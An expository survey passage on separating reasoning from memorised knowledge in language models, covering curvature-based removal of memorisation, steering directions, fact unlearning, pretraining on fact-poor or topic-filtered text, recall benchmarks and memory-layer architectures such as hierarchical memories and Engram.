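Karpathy wanted to remove most of a model's knowledge and keep its cognitive core. The most direct way to try this is to cut the parts of the weights used for memory out of an ordinary trained model. Knowledge editing changes the answer to one chosen question, but removing memorisation has to work on a vast amount of content that nobody has listed.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) made the most substantial attempt to remove memorisation from a trained model, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They work at Goodfire, whose summary of the paper, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, quotes Karpathy's remarks about the cognitive core as part of the motivation.

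### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

The method depends on how the training penalty, or loss, responds to small changes in the weights. Moving a trained model's weights a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by about ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. When the curvature is high, even a small change raises the loss a lot.

Earlier studies measured the penalty on a single memorised example and found high curvature. Exact recitation depends on precise weight settings, so a small change can break it. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that the pattern reverses when the penalty is averaged over many examples.

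Suppose there are 1,000 passages. One direction in the weights supports a general skill and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average curvature is 1. Another direction is used only to recite one passage. Its curvature is 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is only 0.1. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore remove much of the recitation and little general ability.

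Measuring curvature exactly is impractical in a large model. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the full table of curvatures has a trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two tables of a million entries each. Their edit has four steps:

1. **Collect statistics.** They run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they record the vector a that enters it and the gradient g at its output, which measures how much the penalty would change if each output number changed.
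2. **Approximate the curvature.** They average the outer products of these vectors to get A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. K-FAC then estimates the curvature as F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by the whole of A.
3. **Rewrite the matrix.** Let the columns of U_G and U_A be the eigenvectors of G and A, with eigenvalues λᵢ and μⱼ. The researchers compute C = U_Gᵀ W U_A. Each entry Cᵢⱼ is the amount of one component, uᵢvⱼᵀ, in the original matrix, and the curvature of that component is about λᵢμⱼ.
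4. **Drop the flat components.** They keep components in descending order of λᵢμⱼ until these account for a chosen share of the total curvature. They set the other entries of C to zero and convert back, which gives W′ = U_G(C ⊙ M)U_Aᵀ, where M contains a 1 for every component they keep and a 0 for the rest.

If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for G and 3 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, a total of 20. The first component alone has 60% of the curvature, so a 60% threshold keeps it and discards the other three.

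The procedure doesn't need a list of things to forget, and it needs no labels because the gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. Before changing any weights, the researchers checked whether memorised text used the flat components more. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

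### What the edit removed

The researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 and kept 60% of the curvature. They tested the model on training passages that it could recite, giving it 64 tokens and checking the next 48. They also asked it to supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations, which they had not used to choose the settings.

For comparison, they tried BalancedSubnet, an existing unlearning method, meaning one that removes chosen information from a trained model while keeping the rest. BalancedSubnet takes a list of passages and learns which individual weights to switch off. They also tried a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components by size without using any data.

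| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit removed far more of the unseen quotations than BalancedSubnet did and left the model's output more readable. After BalancedSubnet, the model often responded to a memorised beginning by repeating the word "measure". SVD, which ignores curvature, did almost as well as the curvature edit on this model. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of quotations intact against 39.6% for SVD.

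Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 means that the average penalty on ordinary text grew by about a quarter of a bit per token. That is a substantial decline in performance, although some of it may come from names and phrases that the model was meant to lose.

The edited model could still reproduce some very common passages. It continued the preamble to the US Constitution, but inserted "London" into the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book. It also still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but then repeated the sentence about the capital, whereas the original model went on to call Paris the largest city in France.

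### Facts between recitation and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited model a range of standard tests. It kept the following shares of its original scores:

| Kind of task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On the same trivia questions, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had to answer from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page.

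Recalling facts therefore depends on the flat components more than logical tasks do, but much less than recitation does. This is plausible, because a model can state that Paris is the capital of France in many wordings, and it uses some of the same components to state the capitals of other countries. The edit is therefore a poor way to remove facts. It stopped the model from reciting most memorised text, but the model kept at least about three-quarters of its closed-book score.

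Across 26 factual relations, accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. The researchers ranked the relations only roughly by frequency, using a ranking from an earlier OLMo model trained on different text. Chief executives were also the relation that Hernandez and colleagues could not capture with a linear formula, so rarity may not be the only reason for the loss. Still, a method that removes obscure facts first and keeps common ones comes fairly close to Karpathy's basic curriculum.

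Damage to arithmetic is the main obstacle. In one word problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. Its score on the computer science questions in another test hardly changed.

One explanation is that the model had memorised many sums. Goodfire compares this to people's reliance on multiplication tables, and Lindsey and colleagues found a memorised table of one-digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But exact calculation may instead need specialised machinery that few other inputs use, and such machinery would have low curvature on average even if it followed a general rule. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. In either case, low curvature is a sign that few inputs use the machinery,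 whether or not it stores a fact.

### How much reasoning did the model keep?

The logical tests were mostly short puzzles and questions with brief answers, and didn't include long proofs, planning or substantial programming. On some of them, the original model did too poorly for any loss to show. In tracking seven shuffled objects, it scored 15.2% before the edit and 16.8% after, while guessing among seven options would give about 14%.

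The gains on a few logical tasks are also weak evidence that forgetting improves reasoning. The score on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but in an example the paper prints, the edited model corrects the original's answer only because two mistakes cancel out. Like the original, it evaluates "False or not True" as true. It then combines this with "False" using "and", where the original had used "or". Accuracy fell on two other tasks in the same set of reasoning tests, from 62.4% to 39.6% for counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% for arithmetic with several steps.

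The researchers found the best layers to edit by trying many combinations, and they needed passages the model was known to have memorised to do this. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect some could resurface after further training. The edit doesn't make the model smaller, because each matrix keeps its original size. Goodfire suggests training a few useful abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, back into an edited model, but reports no test of this. OLMo-2 7B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may store arithmetic differently.

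Recitation depends on attention as well as MLP layers. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off attention heads that a model didn't need for predicting a benchmark text. When they removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, the number of passages it recited for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473. Perplexity on that benchmark improved from 10.1 to 9.2, whereas removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.8. Choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, and removing that set also reduced recitation, so no small group of heads seems responsible. They didn't test factual questions or reasoning, and they measured performance only on the type of text used to choose the heads, so the removed heads may still be useful for other tasks.

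### When the separation fails

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the curvature idea on networks small enough that they could compute each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the classifier did nearly as well as before on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated performance on photographs from memorisation of the noise images.

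The outcome also depended on which data they used to measure curvature. They trained another classifier on photographs after giving 10% of them wrong labels. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled photographs, editing all the layers favoured the true labels. When the sample included mislabelled photographs, the separation failed across the whole network, though it remained in some individual layers. This could be a serious problem for language models, because no portion of ordinary text contains general patterns without particular facts.

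A simple linear model explains why the edit can help or harm. Each example has r useful features and d random ones that act as a barcode, identifying the example without revealing anything about its label. If some training labels are wrong, the model uses the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the error on new examples by

noise × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of training examples and "noise" is the variance that the wrong labels add. With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is about 11% of the noise. With 500 barcode features it is slightly more than the noise itself.

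In practice nobody has labelled the barcode, so anyone editing the model has to identify it by its low curvature. A weak but useful feature can also have low curvature, in which case the edit removes both. Bernstein and colleagues found that removing nothing works best when few labels are wrong.

They did find one case where forgetting restored a general ability. They trained small transformers to work out a hidden linear rule from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of this ability as they memorised the rules in the training set. Removing flat directions from an MLP layer restored about half of the lost ability, while the same edit to an attention layer made performance worse. The researchers take this as support for the idea that "intelligent yet ignorant" models could be possible. But these models could memorise their limited set of training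 rules instead of using the general method, whereas facts such as capitals don't replace a general method.

### One direction for reasoning and recall

Other researchers have looked for the division in a model's hidden states instead of its weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took the hidden state at the end of each question and subtracted the average for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions:

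r = mean h(reasoning) − mean h(recall)

The reasoning set included school mathematics, and the recall set included questions about obscure people and places. For MMLU-Pro, a broad test, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers split the questions at 0.5.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the direction r separated the two kinds of question across subjects and languages. In LLaMA 3 8B, a question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and remembered syntax, fell near the boundary.

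To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Hong and colleagues shifted the hidden state as the model answered:

new h = h + αr

A positive α moves the state towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. In one example, LLaMA 3 8B had to say how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. Its reasoning led to the wrong answer, v/4. After a shift towards recall, it answered v, which is correct because the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency.

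Choosing the sign to suit the type of question improved most scores. On the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 9B rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. Gains on GSM8K were much smaller, between 0.8 and 4.1 points. The recall half of MMLU-Pro also improved by up to 12.6 points, so part of the benefit may be specific to that test rather than reflect reasoning or memory in general. The researchers also had to know the type of each question, and they tuned α on similar questions beforehand.

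These experiments show that the direction influences answers, but it doesn't separate a store of facts from a reasoning mechanism. Shifting a hidden state doesn't change any of the model's weights. The labels are also uncertain, because a model might answer a "reasoning" question from memory.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, computes the direction once, before training starts, and uses it throughout training to judge whether an answer leans towards reasoning. The paper assumes that the direction will stay roughly the same, because a term in the training objective limits how far the model can change.

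*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same after further training. Using 400 questions, Nabi found a direction in Qwen3-0.6B that separated mathematics problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. Nabi then computed a new direction for a public version of the model that someone else had trained further with reinforcement learning. The new direction separated the questions almost as well, but its cosine with the old one, averaged over the layers, was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. In one of the middle layers the cosine was 0.17.

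The information survived, but its position in the hidden state changed, so a direction measured before training may be less accurate for the trained model. Nabi studied one very small model and didn't test the method from *Reasoning or Memorization?*, whose limit on change may keep the direction steadier.

Nabi also found that a simple classifier could sort the questions with 96% accuracy using only which words each one contained. The direction might therefore partly reflect the vocabulary of mathematics problems. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a stronger case of this problem. Simple classifiers appeared to separate deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning perfectly in a model's hidden states, but their accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of task format. Steering the model had no effect specific to any type of reasoning.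 There is stronger evidence for the direction that Hong and colleagues found, since it held across several formats and languages and shifting it changed the answers.

### Unlearning fifteen facts

*Digital Metabolism* makes the boldest claim, that forgetting facts can push a model towards a "pure neural logic core". Its experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 15 well-known facts linking cities to countries. Training minimised four terms together:

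total = L_context + 2·L_probe + L_suppress + 5·L_KL

- **L_context** rewards the right answer when the prompt contains the fact.
- **L_probe** involves a small classifier that tries to identify the entity from the hidden state at layer 20. The classifier learns normally, but training reverses its signal to the rest of the model, which learns to make the classifier fail.
- **L_suppress** penalises the right answer when the prompt doesn't contain the fact.
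- **L_KL** keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

The method suppressed the 15 facts. Without a source, the model's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to chance (6.7%, or one in 15). With the fact in the prompt, the model was always right. A comparison model trained only to answer from the prompt still recalled 95% of the facts, so learning to use a source doesn't by itself erase memorised facts.

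The evidence about logic is much weaker, consisting of two GSM8K problems that the original model had already solved. The altered model set out its work under headings such as "Step 1", and both printed answers break off before the final result. The paper gives no GSM8K accuracy for either model. It says that the new layout might be a side effect of L_KL and that the evidence shows a correlation at most. It also describes a control trained only to suppress the facts, but leaves it out of the results table.

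A mathematical argument is meant to explain why logic should survive. If the gradients for facts and logic are nearly perpendicular, a small step that changes one hardly affects the other:

|change in logic penalty| ≤ ηδ · |∇fact| · |∇logic| + smaller terms

Here η is the step size and δ is a limit on the cosine between the gradients. The measured cosine was 0.11, but that was between the gradients for recalling facts and for answering from a prompt, and nobody measured it for mathematics. The bound also covers only a single small step on one term, whereas the experiment used four terms and made 50 passes through the data.

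The model may have lost more than the 15 facts. *Digital Metabolism* says that the model retains the concept of a city, but one of the paper's plots shows the hidden states for cities mixed in with those for fruits. Such plots compress many dimensions into two and can mislead, so this one doesn't prove that the concept was damaged. The paper reports no test of whether the model could still recall other cities or tell a city from a fruit.

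## Training models on text with few facts

Removing memorised material from a trained model can damage useful skills such as arithmetic. A developer could instead train the model on text with few facts, so that it never stores most facts. This would only help if a model can learn to reason without seeing as many facts as usual.

### Learning from rewards instead of text

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token prediction ties reasoning to knowledge. A model trained on "5+3=8; 2+1=3" can lower its penalty by learning that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Most text on the internet also gives results without the working, such as "3 × 4 = 12", which is easy to memorise, rather than "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12", which shows a method.

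To test how well reasoning transfers, they asked six models to write simple programs in two obscure languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. Befunge programs run in any direction across a grid. Either language can express any algorithm that Python can, but models see little of them in training. The prompt explained all the rules and included worked examples. These are the scores of two OpenAI models, with ten examples for the printing tasks:

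| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainf\*\*k: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| Brainf\*\*k: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainf\*\*k: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorials | 0% | 0% |

The models can easily do these tasks in Python, so their skill transferred badly. But the experiment doesn't show that stored knowledge caused this, because it included no comparison model that knew less. Brainf\*\*k also requires long, exact counting. To print the letter K, a program has to bring a number on the tape to 75. All six models date from 2024, and the best, o1, had ordinary pretraining before a long course of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Pretraining on text evidently did not prevent it from improving.

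Han and colleagues also compared two ways of training programs to play Go on a small board. One program learned by imitating games between top players and then improved through reinforcement learning. The other used reinforcement learning from the start. The second program won 66% of games against the first, and 92% when a stronger penalty kept the first close to its original style of play. Developers use a similar penalty on language models, which may otherwise learn to produce gibberish that earns rewards. Han and colleagues accept that both programs could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training.

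In a test on language models, Qwen 1.5B had to pick which of four vectors was perpendicular to a given one. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first trained it on questions with bare answers and then used reinforcement learning, it got every training question right but only 80% of new ones. This supports their point about answers without working. The test can't show what happens without pretraining on text, because both versions started from the same pretrained model.

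They make three proposals:

1. **Rewards from the start.** Reinforcement learning would replace next-token prediction as the first stage of training.
2. **Artificial tasks.** A model that picks at random from some 40,000 tokens will almost never hit on a correct solution, so it gets no rewards to learn from. It would therefore begin with tasks such as logic games that use few symbols, and move on to larger vocabularies. To transfer its skills to language, developers would keep its middle layers and adapt those that read and produce tokens.
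3. **A separate memory.** The model would reason over a short input and learn when to read from and write to an external store. A short input gives it fewer accidental correlations to exploit. Altman's ideal was the reverse, a tiny model with a trillion tokens of input.

Han and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. If somebody's coffee is unbearably hot and they pour it into another cup, most people would guess that the second cup is porcelain rather than metal, and it is hard to say whether they remember this or infer it. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate its own data, and skills learned in games may not carry over to language. The evidence that they will is indirect, such as the fact that developers often train models on code before natural language.

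Other researchers have since tried versions of the separate memory, such as *Co-LMLM*, and some now give models a search tool during pretraining. The proposal to start with rewards is harder to carry out. A project from August 2026 gives some evidence about it, although its models first learned from text in the usual way.

### A model trained on primary-school text

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters only on material suitable for US elementary schools, from kindergarten to grade 5 (roughly ages 5 to 11). For each size, they also trained a control on unfiltered text, with the same design and number of tokens, so any difference between the two models should come from the content of the text.

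They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and filtered it in four stages:

1. **Vocabulary.** They discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words are ones that people typically learn after the age of 12.
2. **School level.** Google's Gemini labelled a sample of documents by level, and the researchers used the labels to train two cheaper classifiers. Labelling the whole collection with Gemini would have cost about $46 million.
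3. **Notation.** They removed documents that contained algebraic equations, exponents, roots or similar symbols.
4. **Telltale words.** They scored each word by log₂(rate in advanced text / rate in elementary text) and avoided documents with high-scoring words. A word that is eight times as common in advanced text scores 3.

This left 88 billion tokens. On a separate set of school texts, the filter rejected every passage above grade 5, but also about 65% of the passages it should have kept.

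The largest model did about as well as its control on elementary mathematics but fell further behind at each more advanced level. It showed the same limit on science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Li and colleagues then tried three ways of getting the model beyond the limits of its training text.

Larger models did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better on those from grades 6 and 7, which build on the same arithmetic, but all three sizes scored close to zero on grade 8 problems. The smallest filtered model beat its control on elementary problems, which Li and colleagues attribute to the absence of algebra and calculus that would have used some of its limited capacity. This is some of the most direct evidence that learning unneeded material can weaken a skill. However, the advantage disappeared in the larger models, and extra practice could explain part of it, because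 the filtered model saw far more elementary text than its control did.

**Further training** consisted of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. It clearly improved elementary mathematics but did little for harder problems. Using questions from all levels in the reinforcement learning, rather than only elementary ones, made no difference. The control improved much more on the harder problems. These results are weak evidence against the idea that rewards can teach new concepts, because the method gave them little chance to. It compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens whatever led to the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. The researchers also repeatedly filtered the training questions, keeping only those the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. Han and colleagues want to begin with easy artificial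 tasks to avoid this lack of early successes.

**Examples in the prompt** also failed to extend the model's range. The researchers showed the 5-billion-parameter model three solved problems of the relevant kind before each question:

| Prompt | Elementary problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in ordinary prose | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as equations only | 17.0% | 1.6% |
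| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

Step-by-step explanations of the method had no effect either, though a stronger model might have made better use of them. This one solved only about a third of the elementary problems, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the prompt may work less well in a model of this size than in leading models.

The model did not express doubt when it lacked the relevant facts. It described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as "a cat with two faces", and E = mc² as both a mathematical constant and a famous *Star Wars* character. A fact-poor model would therefore need separate training to answer "I don't know" when it can't answer correctly.

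### Missing facts and missing concepts

These results are weak evidence against a fact-poor core, because the filter removed concepts along with facts. The model failed at grade 8 mathematics because it had never been taught about negative numbers or algebra, which Karpathy doesn't propose leaving out. The results don't show whether removing only facts, such as the birthdays and founding dates, would have hurt its performance.

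A better test would remove facts such as birthdays from the training text but keep concepts such as algebra. Choosing whole documents can't achieve this, because the same page often explains a concept and mentions particular people, places and dates. *Knowledgeless Language Models* comes closer by replacing names with placeholders, and the rewriting of training text that Karpathy had in mind might too.

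LittleLearner does count against the more ambitious idea that a small core could look up anything it lacks. A model can use a source that says Paris is the capital of France just by finding the right word and copying it, but to use an explanation of negative numbers, it has to apply an unfamiliar method to a new problem, which LittleLearner couldn't do. A core would probably need a wide range of concepts in its weights, even if most facts could be stored elsewhere.

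The model's results also give little support to the hope that limited knowledge makes a model learn like a child. The model was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although schools teach one-digit division first. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a simulated 12-year-old.

### Leaving out one field

Removing a single field from the training text does much less damage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to release freely downloadable models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on text without documents related to the topic. They measured the effect with questions about harmless biology that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

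Their filter first searched documents for technical terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

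The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of physical common sense, reading short passages and subjects other than biology. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they saw all the options together, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone.

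The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. In earlier work, a few hundred steps of further training had usually been enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Even after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models still knew less about the topic than the unfiltered one. Leaving information out of pretraining therefore seems a more reliable way to keep it from a model than suppressing it later.

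The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer closed-book but easy for a non-expert who had the abstract of the relevant paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. This is a weakness to a safety researcher, since a search tool could supply what the filter had removed, but anyone who wants a cognitive core would want a fact-poor model to work this way.

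LittleLearner did not benefit from explanations, but it had to learn a procedure, whereas the biology models already had general scientific and linguistic knowledge and only had to find an answer in a passage. The filters also differed greatly in scope. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of their documents, while fewer than 4% of FineWeb-Edu samples reached the last of LittleLearner's classifiers. A model that misses one field can still learn general concepts from the others.

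Removing field after field could still harm a model. The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* were mostly short multiple-choice questions, which might not reveal a modest loss of reasoning. More importantly, the long tail of arbitrary facts is spread across nearly every kind of document, including those that teach a model to reason, rather than contained in one field.

### Small models that reason well and recall little

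Some widely available models already combine good reasoning with poor recall, mostly because they are small. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures recall with a set of questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew from academic and industry sources. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It gives two main figures:

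accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The second figure is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partial answer, when it fails to give the right one.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters from August 2026, scores well on general tests but poorly on factual recall. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it came within one point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on Artificial Analysis' general index at the time. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, it scores 90.5% on GPQA-Diamond but only 17.3% for accuracy on the current version of the recall test. The highest accuracy listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

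The model must know a good deal of physics, chemistry and biology to answer the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. It mainly lacks more specialised information. This is fairly close to what Karpathy wants, although the model is 27 times the size of the billion-parameter core he imagined. Alibaba has already released a successor.

The same contrast appears in other families of models. These scores come from the original version of the test. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores tend to be lower.

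| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 12.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 14.7% | 82% |
| Inkling Small | 276 billion | 31% | 57% |
| Inkling | over 800 billion | 40% | 63% |

The company Thinking Machines makes Inkling and Inkling Small. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling Small scored slightly higher than Inkling on GPQA-Diamond, 89% against 87%. Inkling Small has weaker recall, which is typical of models with fewer parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

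A model's general ability can improve while its recall of facts barely changes. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model scored 27 on the general index, up from 18 for its predecessor of the same size, while its recall went from 12.7% to 12.8%. This fits the pattern that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found across many older and newer models.

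A model can have poor recall without constantly making up answers. Qwen3.8 27B has a hallucination rate of about 29%, so it answers about 24% of all questions wrongly and declines or partly answers 59%. Qwen3.5 9B, whose recall was similarly poor on the easier version of the test, answered about 70% of the questions wrongly. Qwen3.8 27B still gives more wrong answers than right ones.

Small models also produce longer output when they reason. Qwen3.5 9B generated about 260 million tokens to complete the tests behind the general index in March 2026, three times as many as the largest model in its family, which has 397 billion parameters. Reasoning still declines at the smallest sizes. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 32 on that index, the 2-billion one 16 and the 0.8-billion one 9.

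A small model may be trained on the same facts as a large one and fail to retain most of them, so low recall doesn't mean that its training text contained few facts. It may also have learned techniques from examples it can no longer recall. These models therefore don't show whether a model could have learned to reason from text that never contained those facts.

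## Keeping facts in a separate part of the weights

Filtering facts out of the training text can also remove useful concepts. Some designs keep all the text but give the model separate weights for storing information. These memory parameters are part of the model, so it can still answer questions without looking up outside text. It uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have billions without much extra computation. The designs differ mainly in whether the model selects these parameters by a learned match, by document, by topic or by the last few words.

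### Memory layers and memorisation sinks

The earliest of these designs is the memory layer, which Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) added to a transformer in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. It works like an MLP layer with a very large number of keys and values, but uses only the values of the few keys that best match the hidden state. To find those keys quickly, it builds each key from two halves. A thousand first halves and a thousand second halves combine into a million keys, so searching them takes about 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oguz and colleagues (2024) extended the design to 128 billion memory parameters and saw the largest gains on factual questions. But the design doesn't stop the rest of the network from storing the same facts.

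Ghosal and colleagues (2025) instead assign memory by document. Their method, memorisation sinks, divides the neurons in the MLP layers into shared neurons, which are active for all text, and sink neurons. Each document activates its own selection of sink neurons, and the selection is the same each time the document recurs in training. Between repetitions, updates from other documents tend to overwrite what the shared neurons have learned about the document's exact wording, but mostly change its sink neurons little, so the memorised wording builds up there. A developer can then switch off the sink neurons and keep the shared ones, which hold what many documents have in common.

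Ghosal and colleagues reported that this method isolated memorised text with little harm to general language ability, in models of around a billion parameters. However, removing that text leaves part of the model's capacity unused. The method also suits repeated passages better than facts, because the shared neurons also learn facts that appear in many documents, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The same group continued this work in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026).

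### A block of parameters for each topic

At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, choose memory by topic. They point out that a small model on a phone permanently keeps Albert Einstein's date of birth in working memory, although a personal assistant hardly ever needs it. Their design combines a small "anchor" model, which is always in use, with a large bank of memory parameters. It works as follows:

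1. Before training, the researchers sort 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity. They split each group into 16 smaller ones and repeat this until there are four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest.
2. They give each group its own block of memory parameters.
3. When a question arrives, a separate program turns it into a vector and finds the closest of the 16 groups at the top level, then the closest of the 16 within that group, and so on. This takes 64 comparisons.
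4. The model fetches the four blocks along this path and adds them to its MLP layers as extra neurons.

If s₁ to s₄ are the sizes of the blocks at the four levels, then

parameters fetched = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

parameters in the bank = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄

The lowest level can therefore hold a great deal without making each fetch much larger. In one comparison, the researchers kept the first three levels at relative sizes of 256, 64 and 16, and increased the fourth from 0 to 4. The fetched blocks grew by about 1%, while the bank grew from 4.6 billion to 18.7 billion parameters. The average score on tests of specific knowledge rose from 39.1% to 40.1%.

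The model is trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The anchor learns from every document, but a block learns only from documents in its group. Updates from unrelated text therefore can't overwrite a rare fact before it comes up again. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of overwriting happened with rare tasks in small networks.

An anchor with 160 million parameters scored 34.1% on the tests of specific knowledge by itself. When it fetched another 18 million parameters from a memory bank of 4.6 billion, it scored 40.3%, close to the 40.9% of an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. The memory helped most with rare facts. One test asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the 20% of elements that appeared least often in the training text, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time. With memory blocks about a tenth of its size, the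 model was right 83% of the time.

This saves working memory but not storage, because the 160-million-parameter model needs a bank almost 30 times its size. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model selects experts separately for each token, so a device has to keep all of them in fast memory. With Apple's model, the device can keep the bank in slower storage and fetch the blocks needed once per question.

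Pouransari and colleagues focused on rare facts and left improving the anchor's reasoning to future work, so their results don't show whether a model reasons better when it can store facts elsewhere. The blocks are also coarse, so deleting one could remove a lot of related information. A question follows only one path through the groups, even when it connects two distant topics.

### Engram, step by step

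Engram, developed by Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, uses the last few tokens to choose which memory to retrieve. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), they argue that an ordinary transformer wastes several layers working out what it could look up. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The hidden state at "Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and doesn't represent Diana herself until the sixth layer.

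At each position, Engram does the following:

1. It ignores differences such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
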